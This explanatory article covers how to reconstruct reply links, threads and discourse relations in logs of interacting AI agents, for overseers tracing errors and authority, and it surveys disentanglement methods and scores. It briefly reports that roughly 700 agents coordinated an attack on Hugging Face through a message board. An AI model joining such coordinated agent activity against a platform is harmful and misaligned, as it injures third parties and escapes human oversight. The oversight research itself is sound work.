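# Reconstructing who responded to whom in the logs of interacting AI agents

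## What a multi-agent log shows and what it leaves out

Reconstructing who responded to whom in the logs of interacting AI agents means recovering the links between messages that a computer has stored only in order of time. An agent is an AI model run in a loop. It reads an input, sends a message or uses a tool such as a web search or a program, reads the result, and continues until the task ends or someone stops it. When several agents work on one task, they start to depend on each other. For example, in a project that began in August 2026, a team of Claude agents worked in parallel for eleven days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude, the only mathematics people wrote was the one line that states the theorem.

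Anyone reconstructing how a group of AI agents reached its result can use two kinds of record. A log stores what the whole group sent and did. A transcript covers what one agent read, wrote and did during its run, and sometimes includes its visible reasoning, which is the working-out a model writes down before it acts. Either record may lack reply links, which run from a message to the earlier message it answers. Messages joined by reply links form a thread.

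In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies and found that logging tools capture each agent's own activity, such as its calls to models and tools, more consistently than they capture interactions between agents. They point out that a tool that records both ends of an exchange must also preserve which agents took part and how the two ends belong together. Without that information, a log can contain everything two agents did but not the connection between them. How much is missing depends on how the group works, and three arrangements are common.

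### One agent at a time

In the most orderly arrangement, a controlling program or a lead agent picks who acts next, and nobody else acts until that step is over. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, set out what a full record of such a run contains. At step $t$ the acting agent $a(t)$ receives an input $x_t$ and produces an output $y_t$, and the log stores

$$o_t = (x_t,\; y_t,\; a(t),\; \text{step id}_t,\; \text{agent id}_t).$$

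The input $x_t$ is the valuable part because it lets a reader look up exposure, meaning whether an agent had a given message in its input before it acted. The input typically includes the original task, messages from other agents and whatever context the system has put together for this step. Chen and colleagues obtained it by placing between the agents and the model a small program that copied every request and response.

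Many logs record less than this. *DoVer* (2025), a system for debugging multi-agent runs, works with session logs in which each entry consists of a step number, an agent's name and the agent's text. Readers can still tell the order of events, since only one agent acts at a time, but they can't tell what the controlling program passed to each agent. It may have been the whole history, a summary or just the last message. Chen and colleagues had this problem with an older collection of failed runs that contained only outputs. To illustrate one of the failures properly, they had to rerun the original system to recover the missing inputs.

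Even when a log includes an agent's full input $x_t$, which might contain thirty earlier messages, it doesn't mark which one the agent was answering.

### A group chat

In a group chat, every agent reads every message. According to the documentation for Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building multi-agent systems, an orchestrator chooses the next speaker, either in rotation or by having a model decide. It broadcasts the speaker's answer to all the other agents before choosing again, so each agent takes its turn with the complete conversation in its input. When the conversation ends, the documentation's sample program prints each message's author and text.

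Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.messages*, a reference page for its AutoGen toolkit, lists the fields a stored message can have: an identifier, the name of the sending agent, the time of creation, the content, the number of tokens the model used, and an open field for extra notes. Only the sender and the content are required for a text message. There is no field for the message being answered. One special type, the handoff message, names a target, but the target is the agent that should take over, not an earlier message. A developer could put reply links in the open field, but the format doesn't require them.

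So in a group chat a reader knows every agent's exposure, and the knowledge is nearly useless for finding reply links, because an agent that has seen every message could be answering any of them. Suppose a chat has $n$ messages and each one after the first answers exactly one earlier message. The second message has one candidate, the third has two, and so on, which gives

$$1 \times 2 \times \cdots \times (n-1) = (n-1)!$$

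possible sets of reply links. For seven messages that is 720. Common sense about what the messages mean gets rid of most of these at once, but the stored fields get rid of none.

### A shared board

On a shared board, agents post when they like and read what they like. Engineers call this a blackboard, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as a data structure that all agents can read from and write to. In the book's sample code, the write function takes the author's name along with the entry, but the read function takes only the name of the entry wanted, so the board can store who wrote an entry but not who read it. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a design in which agents communicate only through the blackboard.

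Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, is a large public example. It opened in January 2026 and by late March reported about 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). Its records are better than those of a group chat in one respect, because the dataset in *MoltNet* (2026) includes the identifier of each comment's parent, so reply links don't have to be inferred. However, the records don't show which other comments an agent had read before posting.

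The log also leaves out each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that configure it. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) notes that outside observers cannot see these instructions, so when an agent brings up a subject, they can't tell whether it was prompted by a post or by its owner. The sender's name also doesn't establish that an AI agent wrote the post. *Behind the Prompt* treats every poster as an agent, but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* points out that the site does not restrict human participation. A copy of the log made from outside is also incomplete. The data behind the March figures include only about 79% of the comments, because the site's interface caps how many it returns per request, and a missing comment may be the one that somebody answered.

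Timestamps on a shared board are only limited evidence of who responded to whom, because when many agents work at once, an agent may not have read the latest messages before it posts. For example, an agent that last read the board at 9:50 may post at 10:02. A message from 10:01 did not influence that post, even if the two seem to fit together well.

Agents can also affect each other without posting anything. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents working in parallel on a shared codebase. If one agent in such a team rewrites a function that another agent's code relies on, the second agent's work changes, but a log of messages doesn't show it.

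### Exposure, reply, influence and blame

People easily confuse four statements about two agents, A and B: that A had B's message in its input, that A replied to it, that A acted differently because of it, and that B is to blame for the result. None of these implies the next, though each sounds like a slightly stronger version of the one before.

An agent can be exposed to a message without replying to it. For example, a translator agent in a group chat might take its turn with forty messages about a budget and one request for a French version of a letter in its input, and reply only to the request.

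An agent can reply to a post without being influenced by it, and Moltbook probably has thousands of such replies. In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) measured how many content words each comment in a large sample shared with the post above it, then subtracted the average overlap with ten randomly chosen posts. For 65% of the comments, no distinguishing overlap remained. One of their examples, "This is what unity looks like!", would fit under almost any post. The site records it as a reply, but it is hard to see what the post contributed to it. Shared vocabulary is a crude test of influence, though. Of the comments that shared no content words with their post, 29% were still measurably close to it in meaning, and an agent might post a platitude and then act elsewhere on what it had read.

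An agent often influences another without being to blame for the result. For example, one agent posts Monday's exchange rate, correctly and with a clear date. On Friday, another agent uses that rate for a payment, even though it was instructed to use the current day's rate. The message changed what the second agent did, but few people would blame the sender.

Going the other way, influence without a reply is perfectly possible: an agent reads a price, uses it and never answers. Influence without exposure is not, because influence here means a change in what an agent did, brought about by a message that the agent had in its input. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, build the same condition into a mathematical model. From the sender, recipients, text and time of every message, they draw one graph with an arrow from each agent to every agent that received something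 from it. A second graph holds what they call realized influence, and its arrows must all be among the arrows of the exposure graph:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{influence}} \subseteq \mathcal{E}_{\text{exposure}}.$$

Classical models of opinion in human networks treat the graph of who reads whom and the graph of who influences whom as the same, assuming that people take into account every neighbour's view they read. Liu and colleagues drop that assumption for AI agents, whose context is limited and whose attention is selective. A log showing that A received B's message therefore does not establish that the message influenced A. But if a complete record of inputs shows that the message never reached A, direct influence can be ruled out, although the content may have reached A through a third agent.

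### The £480 invoice

The following log is invented. A small group of agents has to price an order and send the customer an invoice.

| Message | Sender | Text |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | Planner | "Prices, quote the order. Tax, give the rate." |
| m2 | Tax | "20%." |
| m3 | Law | "That rate rose to 25% on 1 March." |
| m4 | Prices | "The order comes to £400." |
| m5 | Biller | "Noted." |
| m6 | Biller | "Invoice sent for £480." |
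| m7 | Checker | "Approved." |

The right sum was £500, which is £400 plus tax at the new rate of 25%. Biller charged tax at 20%.

Some of the reply links are easy to identify. Law's m3 corrects m2, and both m2 and m4 answer m1. Two other messages separate m4 from m1, so linking every message to the one just before it would give a wrong link here. The link from m5 is unclear. If "Noted." answers m3, alone or together with m4, Biller acknowledged the correction and then ignored it. If it answers only m4, Biller may have missed the correction. The wording fits either message equally well. The position of m5 in the log favours m4, but position is an unreliable guide because m4 itself does not answer the message just before it.

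The same seven lines also mean different things in different kinds of log. In a group chat, Biller had m3 in its input when it wrote m6, so if it missed the correction, it overlooked a message it had received. In a run where a controlling program directs each step and only the outputs are stored, the program may never have passed m3 to Biller, in which case the fault lies in the program. On a shared board, Biller may not have opened m3.

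Who influenced whom and who is to blame are also different questions from who replied to whom. The sum of £480 is £400 × 1.20, which suggests that Biller used the price in m4 and the rate in m2, whichever message "Noted." was answering. Tax gave an outdated rate, Biller charged it and Checker approved the result. Knowing which message m5 answers would change how we judge Biller, but not Tax or Checker.

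### What an overseer wants from the links

The plainest use of links between messages is to help an overseer trace an error to its source. In the invoice log, the wrong sum appears in m6, but the wrong rate entered at m2. The distance can be much greater in a larger group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a failure may pass through several delegations from agent to agent before anyone notices it. Without links, tracing an error is slow even for people who know the task well. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents for long tasks, and all 12 had difficulty reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One of them discovered only by accident that an experiment had a sampling limit of 20 instead of 2,000. They had commissioned the work themselves, so an outside overseer would presumably find it harder.

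An overseer also wants to know who directs whom. If a program appoints an orchestrator, the overseer can find this in the program. On a board, an agent can start handing out tasks without anyone having given it that role, and the log doesn't record who has authority. The overseer can only infer authority from a pattern of one agent making requests and others carrying them out, which requires knowing which actions followed from which requests. Anyone trying to halt such a group, or to learn where its plan came from, would want to start with the agent whose requests the others follow.

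The amount of reading is also a problem. Suh and colleagues observe that agents often present their work as one long sequence, which is difficult to use both because of its length and because the order of the entries may not match the reader's question. Someone asking why the invoice is wrong needs m2, m3, m4 and m6, and perhaps m5. Picking these out of seven messages takes a minute. But agents organised the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on a message board that received more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents in under a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Only about 700 of those agents joined the attack, and much of the traffic concerned other projects. With dependable links, an overseer could pull out the thread that bears on a question and leave most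 of the rest unread.

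## Splitting an interleaved log into threads

People were trying to separate mixed logs into threads long before AI agents wrote any. In a busy chat room, several groups talk at once, and the software stores all their messages in a single list. Researchers call separating these conversations "conversation disentanglement".

Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026), in *APO-DD*, define the task as follows. A log is a sequence of messages in order of time,

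$$C = (u_1, u_2, \ldots, u_n), \qquad u_i = (t_i, s_i, m_i),$$

where $t_i$ is the time of the message, $s_i$ its sender and $m_i$ its text. The output is a set of threads $d_1, \ldots, d_p$ such that every message belongs to exactly one of them. Most systems don't search for threads directly. They look for each message's parent, which is the earlier message it answers, and the threads follow from the parents.

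### Choosing a parent

Zhu, Lau and Qi (2021), in *Findings on Conversation Disentanglement*, give a typical version of the procedure. For each message $u_i$, the program takes the 50 most recent messages as candidates, and it counts $u_i$ itself as one of them. If $u_i$ comes out as its own parent, it starts a new thread. A scoring function $f$ gives each candidate $u_j$ a number

$$r_{ij} = f(u_i, u_j, v_{ij}),$$

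where $v_{ij}$ is a list of measurable facts about the pair, such as the time between the two messages. The program turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{r_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{r_{ik}}},$$

with the sum running over all the candidates, and picks the most probable one.

Once every message has a parent, the program builds a graph from the links and treats each connected component as a thread. Two messages are in the same thread if a path of links connects them, whichever direction the links point.

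In the invoice log from the previous section, every later message links back to m1, directly or through others, so all seven form one thread. Biller's "Noted" (m5) is hard to place. Suppose the program assigns a 48% probability that it replies to m4 and a 44% probability that it replies to m3. The program outputs only the link to m4, without the probabilities, so a reader of the finished graph can't distinguish this link from one with a probability near 100%.

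Keeping only the top-ranked parent discards useful information, because a lower-ranked candidate is often right. The best model that Zhu and colleagues tested ranked the true parent first for 74% of messages and in the top five for 96%. An investigator who needs to place one crucial message would therefore do better with the short list than with the single answer. Zhu and colleagues also tried choosing parents for many messages jointly instead of one at a time. This worked much better when they gave the program the graph's structure in advance, but inferring that structure remained a problem.

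### What the evidence is worth

The usual measure of link accuracy is the F1 score. Precision $P$ is the share of the program's links that are right, recall $R$ is the share of the true links that it found, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Linking every message to the one before it gets an F1 score of 35 out of 100 on the standard test, a set of chat logs from an Ubuntu support channel. Linking each message to the most recent message from the person it names, or to the previous message if it names nobody, gets 36. Names are good evidence where they exist, but only about 48% of the messages in that channel address anyone by name.

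In Zhu and colleagues' paper, the text of the messages contributed surprisingly little. They trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to compare pairs of messages. BERT turns text into learned representations, lists of numbers that capture something of its meaning, which should help it match answers to questions. It scored 47.3, while a small network that used only handcrafted features (time gaps, names mentioned, shared words and so on) scored 69.8. Adding the time gap raised BERT's score to 66.6, and adding all the handcrafted features raised it to 72.6, so most of the improvement came from the time gap.

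Who wrote a message matters too. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2021), in *Structural Characterization for Dialogue Disentanglement*, built a model, now usually called StructuralBERT, with one component that connects messages by the same sender and another that connects a message to those of the people it mentions. On their development data, the F1 score for recovering threads exactly was 33.5 for plain BERT, 45.0 with the sender component, 47.4 with the mention component and 52.6 with both.

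Splitting a log with a few sensible rules avoids the need for training, but the results can be inaccurate. *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement* (Kummerfeld, Athreya and colleagues, 2018) examined 930,000 conversations that an earlier team had extracted from the Ubuntu channel using rules about timing and names, in work that hundreds of papers later cited. Only about a tenth of the extracted conversations were exactly right. One of the rules, which holds only 52% of the time, was that if all of a user's messages that name somebody belong to one conversation, the user's other messages belong there too.

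### Choosing a thread instead

A program can also assign each message directly to a thread, without first identifying the message it replies to. Takada and Mori (2026) did this with large language models in *Rethinking Dialogue Disentanglement for LLMs via Dialogue-Level Assignment and Subsequent Context*. Their program goes through the log from the start. For each message, the prompt lists the threads built so far, with each thread's participants and the time since its last message, and the model either assigns the message to one of them or opens a new thread.

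Choosing a thread is easier than choosing a parent message. To find the parent of "Noted." in the invoice log, a model has to decide between m3 and m4. It can skip that decision when choosing a thread, because both messages are in the same one. But the choice of thread doesn't show whether Biller had acknowledged the correction, which is what we wanted to know. The method also builds on its earlier choices, so an early mistake in a thread remains in every later prompt.

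Takada and Mori's other change was to show the model some of the messages that come after the one it is placing. Later messages can clarify what an earlier one meant. In the invoice log, Biller's use of the old tax rate in m6 makes it a little more likely that "Noted." referred to the price alone. An investigator working on a finished log already has these later messages, but a live monitor would have to wait for them.

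The effect of the two changes depends on the model. Takada and Mori tested four open models on a development set of 2,500 messages, using exact-match F1, the measure of exactly recovered threads that Ma and colleagues used. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, choosing threads instead of parents raised the score from 38.8 to 46.5, and adding five later messages raised it only to 46.9. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, choosing threads lowered the score from 41.2 to 34.1. Google's Gemma 3 27B did better with threads, but adding 20 later messages when it chose parents lowered its score from 29.2 to 10.9. Takada and Mori suspect that it treated the later messages as possible parents.

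Many mistakes by the best open model tested involved short reactions such as "WTF!" or "it is". The model tended to link these to nearby messages without accounting for which conversation the speaker was already in. The prompt may have made this worse, since it included the statement that replies are usually close. Jargon also caused errors. The model associated "hoary", the codename of an Ubuntu release, with Ubuntu, but often treated the word as the start of a new topic.

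### The Ubuntu corpus, and how far people agree

Nearly all of these figures rest on one dataset. Kummerfeld and colleagues annotated 77,563 messages by hand, 74,963 of them from the Ubuntu support channel and the rest from a Linux channel. Both channels ran on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an old text-chat system with no reply button. The Ubuntu messages come from 173 points in time between 2004 and 2018. The annotators were a postdoc, a master's student and three undergraduates, all with a background in computer science. They linked each message to the message or messages it answered, or to itself if it started a conversation. This took them 7 to 11 seconds per message. For the test set of 5,000 messages, several people labelled each sample and the postdoc settled the disagreements.

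Before that last step, the annotators agreed quite well on individual links. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 on the test set. They agreed much less on whole conversations, with an exact-match F1 of only 49.5 between one annotator's threads and another's.

Some of the disagreements were mistakes, but others had no right answer. In one sample, a user asks how to copy and paste in a terminal, two people reply, and the user then posts just "--". As in the "Noted." example, this could be a response to either of them. Either link produces the same threads here. In another sample, a single doubtful link determines whether an exchange between two users is one conversation or two.

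### Four ways to score a grouping

Papers on disentanglement usually report several scores, which can differ widely for the same output. The four below all compare the program's threads with the annotators' threads.

**One-to-one overlap** pairs each true thread with at most one predicted thread, choosing the pairs that maximize the total overlap. The score is the share of messages in that overlap.

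**Variation of information** measures how much uncertainty about one grouping remains once the other is known, in both directions:

$$VI(X, Y) = H(X \mid Y) + H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H$ is entropy. Its largest possible value for $n$ messages is $\log n$, so papers report $1 - VI/\log n$, which makes higher better.

**The adjusted Rand index** measures how often, across all pairs of messages, the two groupings agree on whether the pair belongs together. It corrects for chance, so a random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

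**Exact-match F1** counts only threads that the program recovered perfectly, with no message missing and none added. It ignores threads of a single message.

Suppose the program makes one mistake on the invoice log and decides that m3 ("That rate rose to 25% on 1 March.") starts a new thread. All seven messages belong to a single thread, but the program splits them into {m1, m2, m4, m5, m6, m7} and {m3}.

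The best pairing matches the true thread with the group of six, so the one-to-one score is 6/7, or 86 out of 100.

For the variation of information, knowing the program's grouping leaves no doubt about the true one, since everything is in one thread anyway. The first term is therefore zero. The second is the uncertainty about which of its two groups the program put a message in:

$$\tfrac{6}{7}\log_2\tfrac{7}{6} + \tfrac{1}{7}\log_2 7 \approx 0.59 \text{ bits}.$$

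The maximum is $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits, so the reported score is $1 - 0.59/2.81 \approx 0.79$, or 79 out of 100.

The exact-match F1 is 0, because the only true thread did not come out whole.

So the same output scores 86, 79 or 0. For an overseer, the 0 is arguably the fairest, because without m3 the main thread shows a tax rate of 20%, a price of £400 and an invoice for £480, and nothing looks wrong.

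### Accuracy since 2018

The table gives scores out of 100 on the Ubuntu test set. A dash means the published comparison omits that score. The first row compares annotators with each other, and the other rows compare programs with the final annotation. DiHRL is a 2024 system that adds reply chains and time gaps to a BERT-type model. The scores shown for it are the ones Takada and colleagues list.

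| System | Variation of information | Adjusted Rand | One-to-one | Exact-match F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, before settling disagreements (Kummerfeld and colleagues) | 95.0 | – | 83.8 | 49.5 |
| Vote of ten small networks, 2018 (Kummerfeld and colleagues) | 91.5 | – | 76.0 | 38.0 |
| StructuralBERT, 2021 (Ma and colleagues) | 94.6 | 76.8 | 84.2 | 51.7 |
| DiHRL, 2024 | 94.2 | 81.1 | 84.2 | 48.9 |
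| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned, 2026 | 92.5 | – | 78.0 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, choosing threads with later context, 2026 (Takada and Mori) | 97.2 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, optimised prompt, 2026 (Takada and colleagues) | 94.5 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 43.2 |

Large language models did not help much at first. In *Disentangling Approaches to Conversation Disentanglement* (Pal, Leuski and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini trained on the annotated data did about as well as small networks built from scratch for the task, while the larger GPT-4o without such training did poorly. Much of the problem seems to have been the prompting. On a sample of 500 messages, Takada and Mori first used an earlier team's prompt, which asked for a message's parent and showed no later messages. With that prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 recovered no threads exactly. With Takada and Mori's own method, GPT-4.1 reached an exact-match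 F1 of 31.4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 31.3 to 54.6.

The last row of the table gives the results for a small model running on a single graphics card, an option for anyone who can't send a confidential log to an outside company. Takada and colleagues had a second model rewrite the prompt repeatedly and kept the versions that worked best. The small model's average over seven scores (the four above, plus precision and recall for exact matches and one more measure of overlap) rose from 57.5 with the best hand-written prompt to 68.7. The winning prompt changed how the chat was presented, for instance by adding a list of participants to each thread. Rewriting only the instructions helped less.

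The same paper reports results for newer and larger models with the hand-written prompt. The best exact-match F1 was 61.8, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol with its reasoning off. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, got 60.4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached 61.3 in 2025. The set-ups differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they seem to level off a little above 60. Disagreement among the annotators is a likely reason. If two careful people often draw the boundaries of a conversation differently, a program can't do much better than guess which version the postdoc preferred. The data have also been public for years and may have been in the models' training sets, which would inflate the scores.

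Systems with clustering scores above 80 or even 90 get only half the threads right, mostly because small errors add up. If a program puts each message in the right thread 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it places all the messages of a six-message thread correctly is $0.9^6$, or about 53%. The chance of getting the thread exactly right is lower still, because the program may also add messages from other threads. One misplaced message can spoil both the thread it belongs to and the one it is put in, and a single wrong link between two long conversations merges them into one.

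The clustering scores are also inflated. They include the channel's automatic notices that somebody has joined or left, which are easy to place because nearly all of them stand alone, though exact-match F1 leaves out threads of one message. Even useless output can score high on variation of information. Kummerfeld and colleagues' crudest baseline puts the entire log into one conversation and scores 66.

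Then there is the matter of what none of these four scores measure. They all compare threads. A program that gets every parent wrong but always picks a message from the right thread would get full marks. Only some papers report accuracy on the reply links themselves, and there the figures are less impressive: 73.5 for the ten-network vote in 2018 and 74.4 for Pal and colleagues' GPT-4o mini in 2026. The jump to 61 in exact matches is progress on threads, and it is hard to say how much of it carries over to the question of who answered whom. (Nor does a correct link tell the reader whether the reply accepted the earlier message or disputed it.)

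For oversight, it may be better to recover fewer threads more accurately. Kummerfeld and colleagues also tried keeping only the conversations that all ten of their networks agreed on. Of those, 67% were exactly right, compared with 36% for the ordinary vote, but this method recovered only 21% of the true conversations. An investigator who needs a few reliable threads might accept that tradeoff, though one wrong thread in three is still a lot.

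### Other chats

A method that works only on Ubuntu support chat would be of little use, so how well do these systems travel?

The early evidence was mixed. Kummerfeld and colleagues trained a network on the Ubuntu data and tested it on the Linux channel, where its one-to-one score was 62.8, compared with 75.6 on Ubuntu. But the annotators also agreed less on the Linux channel (75.9 against 83.8), so part of the drop comes from that channel being harder. Even within Ubuntu, the exact-match F1 ranged from 11 to 40 across the ten test samples, and the samples with low scores were largely the ones where people disagreed. Takada and Mori cite earlier work in which models trained on IRC did poorly on Slack, the workplace chat service, until researchers retrained them.

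More recent systems do better. Gouravajhala, Vernier and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Disentanglement*, released the first annotated collection that covers several subject areas. Takada and colleagues applied the prompt they had optimised on Ubuntu, unchanged, to 800 messages from that collection and 3,544 messages from technical Slack chats. The average over seven scores barely dropped, from 68.7 on Ubuntu to 67.9 on the new IRC topics and 66.9 on Slack. Aselstyne and El Mezouar (2025), in *Revisiting Thread Disentanglement in Technical Chat with Fine-Tuned LLMs and Graph-Based Clustering*, report a one-to-one score of 87 on developer chats from Discord, another chat service, without any training on Discord data. Their fine-tuned Llama 2 model scored 74 on Ubuntu, so the Discord chats were probably less tangled.

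Moving a prompt to another model is riskier than moving it to another chat. When the task was choosing each message's parent, one optimised layout raised Qwen3.5-9B's average from 57.5 with the hand-written prompt to 61.3, but lowered Gemma 4 12B's from 69.1 to 48.9. Anyone who borrows a published prompt for a different model should test it first.

### From a chat room to a board of agents

Every test set described so far contains human chat. It is an open question whether the scores hold for logs of AI agents, and there are reasons to doubt that they do, starting with distance.

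All these systems look back over a limited number of messages. On Ubuntu IRC that is harmless. Takada and colleagues measured the distance between reply and parent in 47,500 messages:

| Share of reply links | Span at most |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11 messages |
| 95% | 17 messages |
| 99% | 49 messages |
| 99.9% | 241 messages |

A window of 50 messages therefore contains the parent about 99% of the time. They warn that these distances may not hold for other chats. The distance in messages is roughly the rate of posting multiplied by the time a writer takes to answer:

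$$\text{distance} \approx \text{messages per minute} \times \text{minutes until the reply}.$$

People in a support channel answer quickly. In Kummerfeld and colleagues' data, consecutive messages of a conversation are within two minutes of each other 95% of the time. An agent may read a request, spend an hour running code, and only then post its result. The 70,000 messages and files on the board used in the Hugging Face attack arrived at an average of at least seven a minute. At that rate, an answer that took an hour would have more than 400 other entries between it and the question. A program with a window of 50 entries, which covers about seven minutes, could not find the right parent, however good its model.

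The number of simultaneous conversations matters more than the number of writers. The Ubuntu test samples have between 79 and 221 participants for every 500 messages, but the channel is manageable because ten or fewer conversations run at once 97% of the time. A board where hundreds of agents work on separate projects could have many more conversations at once.

A longer window could help, and current models can read far more than 50 messages, but more candidates mean more chances to pick a wrong one, and processing takes longer. Takada and Mori's open models took about 24 hours to process 2,500 messages on a high-end graphics card. At that speed, 70,000 messages would take four weeks. Newer set-ups are faster, but choosing threads is hard to split among machines because each decision depends on the ones before it.

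The time gap, which helped BERT a lot, would probably also be less useful with agents. It works because people tend to answer what they have just read, but an agent may not have seen the newest messages on the board.

Treating each connected component of reply links as a thread could fail when one message answers several others. This hardly matters in human chat, because an Ubuntu message has 1.04 parents on average, so assuming one parent per message loses few links. But an agent that returns to a board after an hour might answer five requests in a single status report. If the program records all five links, it merges five threads into one, and if it keeps only one, it loses four true links. A few such reports a day could join most of a board into a single thread, making the threads useless even though the links would still be useful.

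Agent logs might be easier to split in some ways. Agents write fewer messages like "WTF!", and if they follow a strict convention for naming each other, their messages would contain evidence that half the Ubuntu messages lack.

Moltbook's records include reply links, so a researcher could test a thread-splitting program by hiding the links, merging the threads in time order and counting how many links the program recovers. Kummerfeld and colleagues point out that such tests have a weakness, because people write differently when the software shows who is answering whom and they don't need to make it clear in words. Agents may well do the same. If so, a test on Moltbook would not represent a board without reply links.

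The more direct way is to annotate a sample of the log in question. Gouravajhala and colleagues found that people without linguistic training could do this accurately, and that sorting messages into sets was about as accurate as drawing links between them. At the Ubuntu annotators' pace, one person would need 60 to 90 minutes for 500 messages. Agents' posts are often longer than a line of chat, so 500 of them might take an afternoon.

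## Labelling what each reply does

In the invoice log, a reply link from m3 to m2 shows that Law was replying to Tax, but not that Law thought Tax was wrong. Discourse parsing adds this kind of information by linking utterances and labelling each link, for example as an answer, a correction or an acknowledgement. For conversations with several speakers, researchers mostly take their labels from segmented discourse representation theory (SDRT), which Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides set out in their 2003 book *Logics of Conversation*.

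### Units, links and labels

An SDRT analysis starts by cutting the conversation into units of roughly one clause each. Message m1 contains two units, "Prices, quote the order" (m1a) and "Tax, give the rate" (m1b). An action, such as placing a block in a computer game, can also be a unit. Each link joins an earlier unit to a later one and has a label, so Correction(m2, m3) means m3 corrects m2.

The common datasets use about 16 labels. The table shows seven, with definitions adapted from *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues, 2026).

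| Label | What the later unit does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answer pair | Answers the earlier unit | "20%." after "Tax, give the rate." |
| Correction | Corrects part of the earlier unit | "That rate rose to 25% on 1 March." |
| Acknowledgement | Shows that its speaker has accepted or achieved what the earlier speaker intended | "Approved." |
| Result | Reports or is an effect of the earlier unit | An invoice goes out after the price arrives |
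| Comment | Gives an opinion on the earlier unit | "That seems high." |
| Clarification question | Asks about something unclear | "Is that before tax?" |
| Continuation | Carries on with the same topic | m1b after m1a |

A unit may have more than one parent. *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) reproduces a game chat in which a player asks whether anyone has clay. Three others say no, and the player writes "oh well", which acknowledges all three refusals. Multiple parents are more common when talk accompanies action. In an example from *Llamipa* (Thompson, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2024), one player places two blocks and asks "like that?", and the other says "not quite", which both answers the question and corrects the building. More than a fifth of units in that paper's Minecraft data have several parents, compared with about 7% in a chat-only dataset. Agents also mix talk with action,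 so their logs may be closer to the Minecraft figure.

Splitting an agent's long status report into clauses means each clause can have its own parent, so a report that covers five threads needn't merge them into one. The parsers below all start from text already split into units. Li and Carenini consider this splitting nearly solved, at about 90% F1.

### The invoice log, parsed twice

Here is one reasonable parse of the log if Biller's "Noted." (m5) answers Law's correction. It treats the requests in m1 as questions.

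| Link | Label |
|---|---|
| m1a → m1b | Continuation |
| m1b → m2 | Question-answer pair |
| m2 → m3 | Correction |
| m1a → m4 | Question-answer pair |
| m3 → m5 | Acknowledgement |
| m4 → m6 | Result |
| m6 → m7 | Acknowledgement |

On this reading, Biller accepted the correction and then ignored it.

If "Noted." answers Prices instead, only one row changes. The acknowledgement then runs from m4 to m5, and nobody has responded to the correction. SDRT also allows a third parse, in which "Noted." acknowledges both messages.

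Bare reply links would show most of this structure, but they would look the same if m3 had been "Thanks, that's the rate I have too." Labels let a program search a large log for problems. It could list every correction that nobody acknowledged, which would find m3 on the second reading. It could also list every acknowledged correction and check what the acknowledging agent did next, which would find m3 on the first reading.

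### Carrying earlier labels forward

Thompson and colleagues built their parser, Llamipa, by training Meta's Llama 3 on annotated conversations. It reads a conversation one turn at a time. For turn $T_i$, the model $M$ receives a window $W_i$ of up to 15 earlier units and the graph $\hat{G}_{i-1}$ of labelled links it has produced so far. It outputs the new links $\hat{E}_i$, and the program adds them to the graph:

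$$\hat{E}_i = M(W_i,\; \hat{G}_{i-1},\; T_i), \qquad \hat{G}_i = \hat{G}_{i-1} \cup \hat{E}_i.$$

Carrying the graph forward gives the model context that single messages lack, but the model then also uses any wrong label as evidence for later ones.

Thompson and colleagues tested this on a recurring pattern in the Minecraft games, in which a player builds something wrong, the other player corrects it, and the first player rebuilds. The rebuilding is a result of the correction, and it also corrects the first attempt. They took cases where the parser had labelled the rebuilding properly, changed the earlier "correction" label in its input to "acknowledgement" without altering the conversation, and reran the parser. Its F1 score for the later corrections fell from 0.71 to 0.52.

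Tomisaki and colleagues found an even stronger dependence on earlier labels. They retrained the same kind of parser and tested it on the Minecraft data with the annotators' labels as context. Replacing the text of all the earlier units with a placeholder lowered the average F1 score in English only from 0.81 to 0.75, but keeping the text and removing the earlier labels lowered it to 0.38. Part of that second drop may come from giving the model input of a kind it never saw in training. Still, a parser that does nearly as well with the earlier messages hidden has learned a lot about how Minecraft games usually go, which could mislead it on a log where agents work differently.

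On average, the damage from early mistakes looks small. Llamipa scores about two points lower on the Minecraft data when it uses its own earlier output instead of the annotators'. Li and Carenini saw only modest gains when they gave general-purpose models the correct earlier links. In *DraDDP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), not carrying the graph forward at all improved the score by 1.2 points. But many of the conversations in these tests are short. Those in *DraDDP* average 13 lines, so an error has few later lines to affect.

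### Scoring links and labels

Researchers report two F1 scores for a parser. **Link F1** counts a link as correct if it joins the right two units. **Full F1** also requires the right label.

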